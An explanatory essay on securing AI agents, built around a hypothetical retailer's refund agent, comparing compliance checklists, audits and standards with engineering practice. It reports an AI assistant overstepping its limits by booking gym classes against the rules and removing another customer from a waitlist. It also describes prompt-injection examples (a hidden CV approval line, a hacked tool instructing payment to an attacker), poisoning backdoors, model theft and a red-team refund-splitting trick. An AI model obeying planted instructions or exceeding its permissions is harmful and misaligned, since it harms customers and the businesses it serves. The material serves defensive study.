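# How organisations prioritise security for AI systems: compliance checklists and engineering practice

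## Securing an AI system and two ways of organising the work

Security for AI systems means protecting models from attackers, along with their data, the software around them and the accounts they act through. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because an AI system runs on servers and networks like any other program, but some of it is new. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, takes instructions in plain language, so anyone who can give it text can try to instruct it.

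Organisations secure their AI systems because a law, a standard or a customer's contract requires it, because they expect security to help them sell, or because their engineers treat attacks as a design problem. People disagree about whether these motives produce equally secure systems, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products.

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an AI agent on its website to answer customers, look up their orders and issue refunds. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and acts through tools and accounts. The retailer rents the language model from a supplier and writes the software around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar case, a furniture shop's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders.

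### What there is to protect

| Asset | In the refund agent | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's language model, perhaps adjusted on the retailer's old support conversations | Copy it, or pass off a doctored version as genuine |
| Training data | The text the supplier collected, plus those conversations | Plant examples that teach a hidden behaviour |
| Text read while running | Customers' messages, order notes, the returns policy | Plant instructions |
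| Connecting software | The code between the model and the order and payment systems, including bought-in components | Break into a weak component and reach the payment system from there |
| Accounts | The credentials with which the agent logs in | Issue refunds under the agent's name |

A model without tools can do harm only through what it writes, but connecting software and accounts let the same model move money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with five other government agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, ties the level of risk directly to the privileges an agent holds. Yet organisations seem to have done least to secure the parts that turn a model into an agent. In a survey of more than 300 professionals by the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, the running text, the connecting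 software and the agent's identity were the assets least likely to have dedicated controls, meaning technical or procedural safeguards (Zeltser, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, 2026).

### The main attacks

Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The retailer's software combines the company's instructions, the customer's message and the order system's output into one prompt, which the model reads as a single stream. The attacker may be the customer or a third party who never uses the agent but leaves text where the agent will read it. Specialists call the second case indirect prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and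 the model may comply. An attacker could hide a similar instruction to the refund agent in a delivery note.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Developers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database doesn't run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should plan for a model that attackers can confuse. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify the same root cause in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a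 catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Filters and special training lower the odds of a successful attack, but neither guarantees protection.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. Model developers gather text from across the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe one way an attacker can exploit this. If a published dataset is only a list of web addresses, the attacker can buy some of the domains and change the content they serve.

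Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and judged that attacks in academic research assumed control of an unrealistic share of the training data. Later work makes that finding less reassuring. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although the larger model had learned from over 20 times more data. If the number of documents needed stays fixed, a bigger training set lowers the share of poisoned data without weakening the attack. Anthropic, a partner in the study, cautions that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. Making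 a model issue refunds on cue would go far beyond that. The retailer's more immediate exposure is probably its own archive of support conversations, since customers wrote half of it.

An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and copying the files that hold its parameters. Without access to those files, an attacker can still send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers, or use the answers to work out the model's internal structure. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered one layer of commercial language models in this way. Limiting the number of queries helps, though a patient attacker with money can get around the limits. A retailer that rents its model leaves most of this problem to the supplier.

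In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the victim through software or services the victim obtained from others. With AI, these can include a ready-made model that somebody has poisoned with a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues point to experiments in which such backdoors survived further training by the developer who downloaded the model. ASD also warns of "squatting", where attackers publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's and wait for a developer or an agent to pick it.

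AI systems can cause harm without being attacked. In August, for example, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Such cases belong to the study of AI misbehaviour more than to security, but the two overlap in practice, because narrower permissions would have limited the damage whether or not an attacker was involved.

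### Motives and methods

A compliance requirement is a control or process that a law, standard, contract or insurer obliges an organisation to have and document. A market differentiator is a quality that leads customers to choose one supplier over another or to pay more. Both are reasons to spend money on security, but they don't determine what to spend it on. Engineering-led security is a method of choosing safeguards by analysing how a particular system could be attacked, then building, testing and monitoring them.

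A firm can do engineering-led security work, meet compliance requirements and use security to win sales all at once. A bank's contracts might require software suppliers to analyse likely attacks and test against them. The supplier then does engineering-led work to meet a compliance requirement, and puts the result in its sales brochure. A certificate that customers insist on is likewise both an obligation and a selling point. BetaNews' *AI threats surge as security teams shrink* covers a survey of 255 security, compliance and IT professionals in which companies were losing revenue because they lacked verifiable security credentials. The survey came from Secureframe, which sells compliance software and so has a commercial interest in publicising that result.

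The two approaches also share material. Vassilev and colleagues wrote their catalogue for people who design, deploy and govern AI systems, and they stress that the guidance is voluntary. However, in a presentation of the 2025 edition, NIST lists helping industry build compliance-checking products as one benefit of the new index. An engineer can use the entry on indirect prompt injection to think through a design, while a firm with a form to complete can buy a filter, mark the item complete and do nothing more. David C advises wariness of any product whose seller claims it stops such attacks.

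Compliance-led and engineering-led teams base their plans on different things. A compliance-led team starts from the list of requirements and works until it can show evidence for each. An engineering-led team starts from the system and works until the attacks it can think of fail or do little damage.

### The refund agent in its first month

The retailer's compliance-led team first finds out which rules apply. The agent handles names, addresses and payments, so privacy law and the payment provider's terms probably apply. The team enters the agent in the company's register of systems and names an executive responsible for the risk. It sends the model supplier a questionnaire and asks for its latest audit report, which records an outside examination of evidence that stated controls exist. Then it writes a policy covering what the agent may do, who approves large refunds and how long the company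 keeps conversations. It switches on logging, because an auditor will want records, and arranges staff training. After four weeks it has a folder with a risk assessment, a signed policy, a list of who has access and a plan for incidents.

This work has a practical use beyond paperwork. ASD also asks organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and a retailer that has not decided in advance who may switch the agent off is likely to decide badly in an emergency.

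The engineering-led team begins with a diagram marking every point where text enters from someone the retailer does not control: the chat window, delivery notes, and product reviews if the agent can read them. The team assumes that some of this text will fool the model. It then asks, as David C recommends, what an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. If the refund tool accepts any order number and amount the model supplies, the attacker could refund other people's orders for any sum.

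The team therefore rewrites the tool to use ordinary code, which the wording of a request cannot override. The code takes the customer's identity from the login and issues a refund automatically only if three conditions hold: the order belongs to that customer, the refund plus any earlier refunds on the order does not exceed the price paid, and the amount is no more than $50. A person must approve larger refunds. The code makes these checks at every request. ASD describes what can happen without such checks, using the example of a support-ticket agent that relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the stored permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

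The next step is red teaming, in which authorised testers attack the system to find weaknesses before others do. A tester with a $400 order asks for eight refunds of $50 and gets them all without human review. The team then limits refunds to $50 per customer per month. A customer can still persuade the agent to refund a lamp that works, and none of these rules will detect it. But a thousand dishonest customers could now take at most $50,000 in a month, and the retailer can decide whether that loss is acceptable.

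Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two stricter designs. In one, the agent only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results. In the other, the software deletes the customer's message before the model composes its reply, so instructions hidden in the message cannot affect the reply. The fixed menu makes the agent less useful, because it will turn away legitimate requests that its designers did not foresee.

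Both teams would do much of the same work that month. Each would restrict what the agent can reach, require human approval for large refunds, keep logs, vet outside components and prepare for an incident. ASD recommends all of these in one document. The teams differ in when they consider a task finished. The compliance-led team considers human approval in place once a written procedure exists and a sample of large refunds carries signatures. The eight small refunds would have passed by that measure. The engineering-led team would also want to know whether the approver reads the requests, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, tired people approve unsafe actions. But this team may keep customers' conversations for longer than the law allows because they are useful for spotting attacks, and it may leave no record from which a successor or a court could reconstruct its reasoning.

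Both teams could also fail to ask first whether the agent should issue refunds at all. ASD advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The trade publication CMSWire grades customer-facing agents by how much authority they have, from reading an order's status, to recommending a refund, to acting after approval. An agent that only recommends refunds would be a cautious place to start.

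### How to read the surveys

Most of the figures on how organisations go about this work come from surveys, which need to be read with care, starting with who sponsored them. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* draws on responses from more than 300 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives who usually run an organisation's security) and other security executives. It presents identity infrastructure, which Okta sells, as "both the problem and the solution" for AI agents. The answers may be accurate, but a sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers go in the headline.

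Who answered matters just as much. Zeltser and Yu, who created the framework that their survey benchmarks against, recruited through an open call on the web, which eNewsPF carried as a press release. People who already care about AI security were presumably more likely to respond. Grosse and colleagues, mostly university researchers, recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities of AI practitioners. They paid nobody and tested their questions on ten people beforehand. Their sample is not random either, but they asked for facts that a practitioner would know, such as whether outsiders can reach the training data, and did not restrict the survey to people with a security background.

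Sample size is a lesser concern, though small samples make small differences harder to detect. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* is based on 113 CISOs. Even if they were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, compared with about six for 300 respondents.

Nearly all these figures are self-reported. The consulting firm BCG found that CISOs with more AI-specific controls were far less likely to report significant harm from incidents such as data leaking into AI tools, but nobody inspected the systems. The controls may work, but the same result could appear if CISOs who think well of their programme describe both its controls and its results generously, or if richer companies have more controls and fewer incidents for other reasons. Results can also depend on how a question is worded. In a survey by the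 security vendor Check Point, which TechInformed reported, 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies and 14% actively enforced and audited them.

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems or using AI to defend other systems, and vendors often don't distinguish between the two. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* lists, one after the other, that 92% of security leaders are concerned about the security implications of AI agents and that 96% find that AI improves their defences. Only the first figure is about protecting AI systems. EY reports that the share of senior security leaders who devote at least a quarter of their cybersecurity budget to AI should rise from 9% to 48% within two years, but that money is for AI tools that defend other systems, so it would be wrong to cite it as spending on protecting AI.

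Polls that name different people as responsible for AI security may not contradict each other. In the Check Point survey, 44% of organisations named the CISO or security team as primarily accountable, 40% a cross-functional committee and 36% the head of IT or IT leadership. These figures total 120%, so some respondents must have given more than one answer. Aikido, another vendor, let respondents choose several answers when it asked who would be held accountable if a flaw in AI-written code caused an incident, and 53% chose the security team. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Google, 53% also named security teams, but as leading the protection of AI. The match is a coincidence, since one question was about blame after a failure and the other about who does the work. Zeltser and Yu counted shared accountability with no primary owner separately, and one in eight of their respondents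 described their organisation that way. A company whose CISO sits on an AI committee could appear under the CISO in one of these polls, under the committee in another, and under both in a third.

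## What standards, audits and laws require

After a month, the retailer's compliance-led team had a folder of policies, risk assessments and access lists. Outsiders have little reason to trust those documents without an independent review, which companies usually arrange through a SOC 2 report or a certificate against an ISO standard. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and the newer ISO/IEC 42001 covers managing AI. All three are voluntary, although customers can require them by contract.

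### From requirement to certificate

Suppose the retailer decides to sell its refund agent to other shops, and the first large customer wants a SOC 2 report before it signs. The retailer first sets the scope by describing the system the auditor will examine and choosing which groups of criteria to include. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. The retailer can cover its own software and leave out the controls at its language model supplier, as long as it states the exclusion in the description.

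Next the company chooses its controls. The criteria are broad. For instance, one requires a company to restrict access to its systems and data to authorised people, but the company decides how. The retailer might write that a manager must approve every refund above $50. The auditor judges whether that control is a reasonable way to meet the criterion, then tests whether managers approve those refunds. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company first assesses its risks and then compares its planned controls with a list of 93 in the standard's annex. It records in a Statement of Applicability which of the listed controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

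Staff then collect evidence such as signed policies, exported settings, lists of who has access, approval records and training logs. Auditors give the least weight to what staff tell them. They prefer to watch a control in use, inspect the records it leaves, or repeat it themselves and compare the results. Secureframe and its competitors sell software that gathers much of this evidence automatically.

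Auditors check samples of records. For the refund control, the auditor asks for a list of all refunds above $50 in the period, picks perhaps 25 out of 400, and looks for a manager's approval on each. Auditors often test a control performed by ordinary code only once, because they expect the code to do the same thing every time. This works for a $50 limit written into the refund tool, but works badly for a filter that relies on a language model, which may catch an attack in one wording and miss it in another.

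A SOC 2 Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the manager who approves refunds went on leave in April without naming a deputy. A Type I report dated 1 March would not show this, but a Type II report for March to August should list the missing approvals if the auditor's sample includes any. Buyers need to read past the opinion at the front, because an auditor can list several failed tests and still conclude that the controls as a whole met the criteria.

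A SOC 2 audit produces an attestation, meaning a professional's signed opinion, rather than a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The customer gets a long report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A Type II report includes each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. An ISO certificate comes from a certification body, whose auditors review the company's documents and then its practice. The company must correct serious failures before the body issues the certificate, but minor ones need only a plan. The certificate is a page or two naming the standard and the scope, and the detailed findings normally stay with the company. A buyer who wants to know which controls an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers should therefore ask for the Statement of Applicability.

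An ISO certificate confirms that the company has a working system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. It does not certify any product, so the retailer could hold both ISO certificates while its agent remained easy to fool.

Finally, organisations have to repeat the work. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but customers generally expect a new Type II report every year.

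### What the main instruments ask of an AI system

| Instrument | What it covers | Obligation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Voluntary | Current edition dates from 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its security | Voluntary | Current edition dates from 2023 |
| UK AI cyber security code | Security of AI systems from design to disposal | Voluntary | Published in 2025; government plans to align it with the ETSI standard |
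| ETSI EN 304 223 | Same ground as the UK code, in more formal terms | Voluntary | European Standard since December 2025 |
| NIST framework profile for AI | Protecting AI, defending with AI, resisting AI-assisted attacks | Voluntary | Preliminary draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Mandatory | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

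ISO/IEC 27001 predates most companies' use of language models and has no controls specific to them, but it covers much of what the refund agent depends on, such as accounts, suppliers, logging and secure development. The audit covers prompt injection only if the retailer lists it among its own risks. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses AI more directly. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, manage the data they use, and assign responsibility for them throughout their life. Security is one of several concerns in the standard, along with fairness and transparency, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence about security.

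The UK code and the ETSI standard specifically address attacks on AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the code, which has 13 principles under five themes: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre then took a leading role in turning it into a standard at ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI first issued a technical specification in April 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 72 trackable items under the specification's 13 principles. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (July 2026) said that an updated code would follow shortly to match the standard.

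ETSI's full standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), also contains 72 numbered provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption puts the standard in national catalogues but doesn't make it law.

ETSI assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator deploys it. The retailer does both, so it has both sets of duties. It would have to keep an inventory of its assets, check its model supplier, document changes to models and prompts, and prepare a plan for incidents. It would also have to limit the agent's permissions on other systems to those the agent needs. The engineering-led team did something close to this when it rewrote the refund tool.

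In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for conformance and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company can conform without reading them. Developers must test before release, but using independent testers and testing again after a major update are only recommended. The drafters may have wanted to spare small firms the cost, and a few of the requirements are demanding. But the recommendations include several of the steps most likely to reveal an attack.

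NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes in six groups: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile selects and ranks those outcomes for a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile for AI with three focus areas. Only the first, "Secure", concerns protecting AI systems. The other two cover using AI for defence and withstanding attackers who use it. The draft assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and adds to it. NIST is also developing separate, more specific sets of controls for different uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

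The profile remains unfinished. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST was still reviewing comments, according to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST (2026) also used that month in a new draft of its catalogue of attacks. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that people at the January workshop raised the profile's stability over time, and an organisation might reasonably wait for the final version before rebuilding its paperwork around this one. Although the profile is voluntary, the consultancy KPMG (2026) expects that regulators and others may use it as a benchmark when they judge whether a company took enough care.

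Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these instruments that carries legal penalties. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers, the companies that place a system on the market or put it into service under their own name, must make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their measures must address poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower maximum fines for smaller firms.

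Article 15 probably does not cover the refund agent, because the Act does not list issuing refunds as a high-risk use. If the retailer used AI to screen job applicants, the provider of that system would normally have to comply. Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the hardware they run on. The retailer's supplier may be one of these makers.

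The high-risk rules, including Article 15, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the new dates. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. It no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, for which sector rules are to set equivalent requirements.

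The European Union gives late technical standards as one reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise describes a wish to let companies see the standards before the rules bind them. A provider that follows these "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply. EN 304 223 was not issued as a harmonised standard, so following it brings no such presumption. The amended Act repeats an existing shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part.

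According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years if its makers didn't significantly change the design.

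The law does not always require an outside auditor either. For most of the listed high-risk uses, providers assess their own compliance and keep the documentation for the authorities, who have broader powers than a hired auditor. The EU's AI Office will usually supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and it can inspect premises, order access to the system and appoint independent experts.

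### Testing before release

A requirement's effect depends heavily on what evidence is enough to meet it. ETSI asks developers to ensure that every system they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process", and asks operators to test systems before deploying them.

The retailer could meet that wording with a one-page form. A developer could paste 20 well-known attack phrases from the web into the chat window, see the model refuse them all, and sign and date the form. The provisions on testing set no minimum number of tests, no list of attacks and no pass mark. A separate provision on handling the risks that a company finds allows operators to weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk.

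Twenty refusals are weak evidence even about those phrases. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the developer would still have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing all 20 fail. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would do better, since they can change their wording after each refusal.

The strongest evidence would come from independent testers who know how to attack language models, working on a full copy of the system with the refund tool connected. Before the tests began, the retailer would write down which results would stop the release, such as any way for a customer to get more than $50 a month without human approval. Like the engineering-led team, the testers would assume that attackers can fool the model, and would test the refund tool directly. They would then plant instructions in text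 that the agent reads, changing them when the defences blocked them. Their report would give the number of attempts and successes for each method. The developers would fix what the testers found, the testers would retest, and the retailer would repeat the whole process whenever its supplier changed the model.

Even the full exercise would show only that skilled people failed to break the system in the time they had. It would also cost far more than the single page, so a small company might reasonably choose something in between. ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, explains how to assess systems against the standard, and an assessor who follows it may ask for more than a signed form. Still, a summary sheet could list either the page or the full exercise as "testing before release: complete".

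When people complain that a requirement is a checklist, they can be taken to mean that the evidence that satisfies it would look the same whether or not the system could resist the attack. The requirement for a signed page fits this definition, because the developer would still have collected 20 refusals from the chat window if the refund tool had accepted any order number and any amount. If the refund tool had been weak, the independent testers' report would have listed successful thefts, so requiring that report is not a checklist.

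On this definition, the same provision can be a checklist in one company and a serious test in another. A requirement isn't a checklist just because it has a box to tick. For example, an auditor can check whether every employee needs a second factor to log in, such as a code from a phone, by looking at the system's settings, which would be different if any employee could log in without one.

Stricter wording doesn't necessarily help either. ETSI also requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which is worded more strictly than a duty to test. But if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, no company can fully demonstrate that a system built on a language model meets this requirement. An assessor would probably have to accept a record of reasonable effort, and what counts as reasonable would again depend on the assessor.

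### The case for requirements

The most practical argument for written requirements is that they set a common minimum. Engineers tend to work on the attacks they find interesting or have met before, and with a list, they also have to deal with the rest. The engineering-led team in the refund example kept customers' conversations for too long. A team working through the ETSI standard would have reached the provisions on telling users how their data is stored and on deleting it securely when the system closes. The market alone may not fill such gaps. DSIT's researchers found that AI security services were more limited or experimental at the end of a system's life than at the design stage. A minimum also matters more to a firm without security specialists than to one whose team would have done the work anyway.

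Requirements also help security staff get funding. A manager who asks for $60,000 to prevent an attack has to argue about a loss that may never happen. It is much easier to argue that a named customer won't sign without a report. DSIT has some evidence on this from a survey of 200 software security firms and 50 AI security firms that Pye Tait Consulting carried out between November 2025 and January 2026. Over half said that clients came to them to meet regulatory requirements, and just under half mentioned contractual obligations. A desire for protection was a more common reason than either. These are sellers' impressions of their customers, from a sample that was not statistically representative, but they suggest that obligation adds to existing demand.

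A shared standard makes it easier for buyers to compare suppliers. Without one, a supplier with 100 customers may have to fill in 100 different questionnaires, and each customer has to interpret the answers alone. Half of the AI security firms in the DSIT survey said they referred to the UK code or the ETSI standard when they created or sold services, so the shared vocabulary seems to be spreading, at least among firms that sell AI security. SOC 2 helps buyers compare suppliers less than its reputation suggests, because each company writes its own controls. Two suppliers can both receive favourable opinions after tests of quite different things. ETSI's numbered provisions would make it easier to compare suppliers line by line, but not to compare how well each supplier had carried out the provisions.

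### What an audit can miss

These advantages depend on the audit covering the part of the system an attacker would use. The SOC 2 report that the retailer requests from its model supplier may cover the supplier's customer website and billing system but not the computers on which it trains models. The report may also list controls that customers have to perform themselves, such as protecting the keys their software uses to connect to the model. If the retailer doesn't read that list, each company can believe the other is protecting the keys.

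An audit report also covers only a fixed period. Suppose the retailer's own audit period ends in August, and in September it gives the agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses. An attacker could now redirect other customers' furniture, but no report will cover the tool until the next one appears, perhaps a year later. Ordinary software has the same problem, but AI suppliers may also change the model underneath a product without changing the product's own code.

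Sampling further limits what an audit can find. If 20 of the 400 large refunds lacked a manager's approval, a failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 27% of the time, and the auditor would report no exceptions. Sampling is reasonably good at finding a control that fails often, but poor at finding a rare event. If an attacker obtained a single fraudulent refund among the 400, a sample of 25 would miss it 15 times out of 16. In security, the rare event is often what matters, because one breach may cause serious harm.

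Reading all 400 approvals would not have caught the tester's eight $50 refunds, because the retailer's control did not cover them. The retailer would have needed a control on the total refunds one customer can receive, and would have had to think of that attack before writing the list of controls to be audited.

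## What engineering-led security consists of

The retailer's engineers might have found the problem of the eight $50 refunds before the tester did if they had asked, while designing the refund tool, how a dishonest customer could get money out of it. Security engineers call this threat modelling. It comes first because engineers need to know which attacks they are guarding against when they limit permissions, run tests and set alarms.

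### Threat modelling

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team plans its work. The team starts from the harm an attack could do and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For each way, it identifies who would act, the techniques they would use and the weakness that makes those techniques work. The person need not be hostile, because an honest customer can run into the same weakness by accident.

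A few entries for the refund agent might look like this:

| Harm | Who causes it | Weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $50 without human approval | Customer who splits one claim into several | The limit applies to each refund separately | Monthly limit per customer |
| Agent reveals someone else's address | Person who plants text in a delivery note | The prompt contains other customers' data | Load only the logged-in customer's orders |
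| Attacker reaches the payment system | Whoever controls a bought-in component | The component can use the refund tool's credentials | Fix its version and isolate it |
| Customer receives the same refund twice | Honest customer whose page reloads | The tool treats a repeated request as new | Count earlier refunds on the order |

Working backwards also saves effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing it for that attack would probably be a waste. But if the retailer's supplier switches to a more capable model, the engineers have to reconsider the attacks they ruled out.

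A threat model doesn't stop attacks by itself, and it includes only the attacks the team thought of. It also goes out of date when the system changes. When the retailer gives the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, the team has to add rows to the table before the tool goes live.

### Limiting the agent's permissions

In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues argue that agent designers should return to rules that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. One rule, least privilege, gives a program only the permissions its task requires and removes any extra ones when the task ends. Another, complete mediation, requires the system to check every request for access, including repeat requests from the same program.

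The refund agent needs to read the logged-in customer's orders and submit a refund request. It doesn't need to search the customer database, change prices or contact the payment provider directly. Its credentials can expire after a few minutes, so a thief has little time to use them. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) reports an expert's advice to move from general policy statements to controls a system can enforce, such as short-lived credentials and least privilege.

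With these limits, an attacker who fools the model can only make it do what its account allows. But the agent must be able to issue some refunds, and no restriction on its account will stop it from issuing an undeserved one. Very tight limits can also backfire. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to disable security measures that get in their way, and a manager who has to approve every $5 refund may ask an engineer to remove the check.

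### Separating untrusted text from authority to act

Zhang and colleagues propose a design called AgentSandbox, which they illustrate with an assistant that books travel. A long-lived agent holds the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent and gives it only the data the task requires. The temporary agent reaches the airline's software through a gateway that uses fixed rules to convert incoming text to a set format and check what goes out. A separate filter checks the temporary agent's answer before the long-lived agent receives it, and the system then deletes the temporary agent.

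In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a hacked flight-search tool returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500. An unprotected agent might obey. In AgentSandbox, the gateway should block the instruction, and any part that gets through affects only that task. Zhang and colleagues describe the design as a conceptual framework, but they report that it substantially reduced privacy risks in their own tests while the agent remained useful.

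They assume that the user is honest, but the retailer's customer may be the attacker, so the retailer has to treat the chat as untrusted along with the delivery notes. One way is to have a model without tools read both and fill in a form with three fields: an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks the form, and only that code can call the refund tool. The form has no field for an instruction to email the customer database.

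The form can still contain false information, since the code will accept "arrived damaged" for an undamaged lamp. If someone later adds a comments box and a second model reads it, planted instructions could again reach a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise designers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text will reveal any private information it was given, so the model that fills in the form should only have access to information the customer is allowed to see.

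### Fixing dependency versions

The agent's connecting software probably includes dozens of components written by other people (dependencies). If the retailer's systems automatically fetch the newest release of each one, a malicious release could enter the product overnight. Attackers carried out a supply-chain attack through LiteLLM, a component that connects software to language models. Engineers guard against this by recording the exact version of each component and a fingerprint computed from its files. The installation stops if a downloaded file doesn't match the recorded fingerprint.

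Pinning a component to one version doesn't help if that version was already malicious when the engineers chose it, and the component keeps its old flaws until somebody updates it. Microsoft's red team found an AI video-processing service that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious file and possibly reached internal systems. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources. The retailer needs to pin versions, review and install updates on a regular schedule, and have a faster process for urgent fixes.

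None of this works well for a rented model. The retailer can't take a fingerprint of files on its supplier's computers, so it can only ask for a particular version and repeat its tests when the supplier withdraws that version.

### Adversarial testing

Testers then attack what the engineers have built. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because a test of the model alone would have missed the FFmpeg flaw, and a weakness in the model may do no harm if the refund tool is strict. They also found that simple techniques often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which typically require full access to the model. The retailer's testers should probably start with the simple tricks an annoyed customer might try.

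Because testers must repeat their attempts many times, Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of an attack, sends them and scores the answers. Help Net Security describes another tool, AutoRedTeamer, from the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo's lab, which chose attacks automatically and cut computing costs by 42 to 58% compared with simpler methods. Koyejo advises organisations with little money to run automated tests whenever they deploy a change and save human testers for high-stakes systems.

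Testing can find weaknesses, but it can't show that none remain. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain why using the example of ordinary software. The number of paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions in it, so 30 independent yes-or-no choices produce more than a billion paths (2³⁰). Testers can try only a sample and have to generalise from it.

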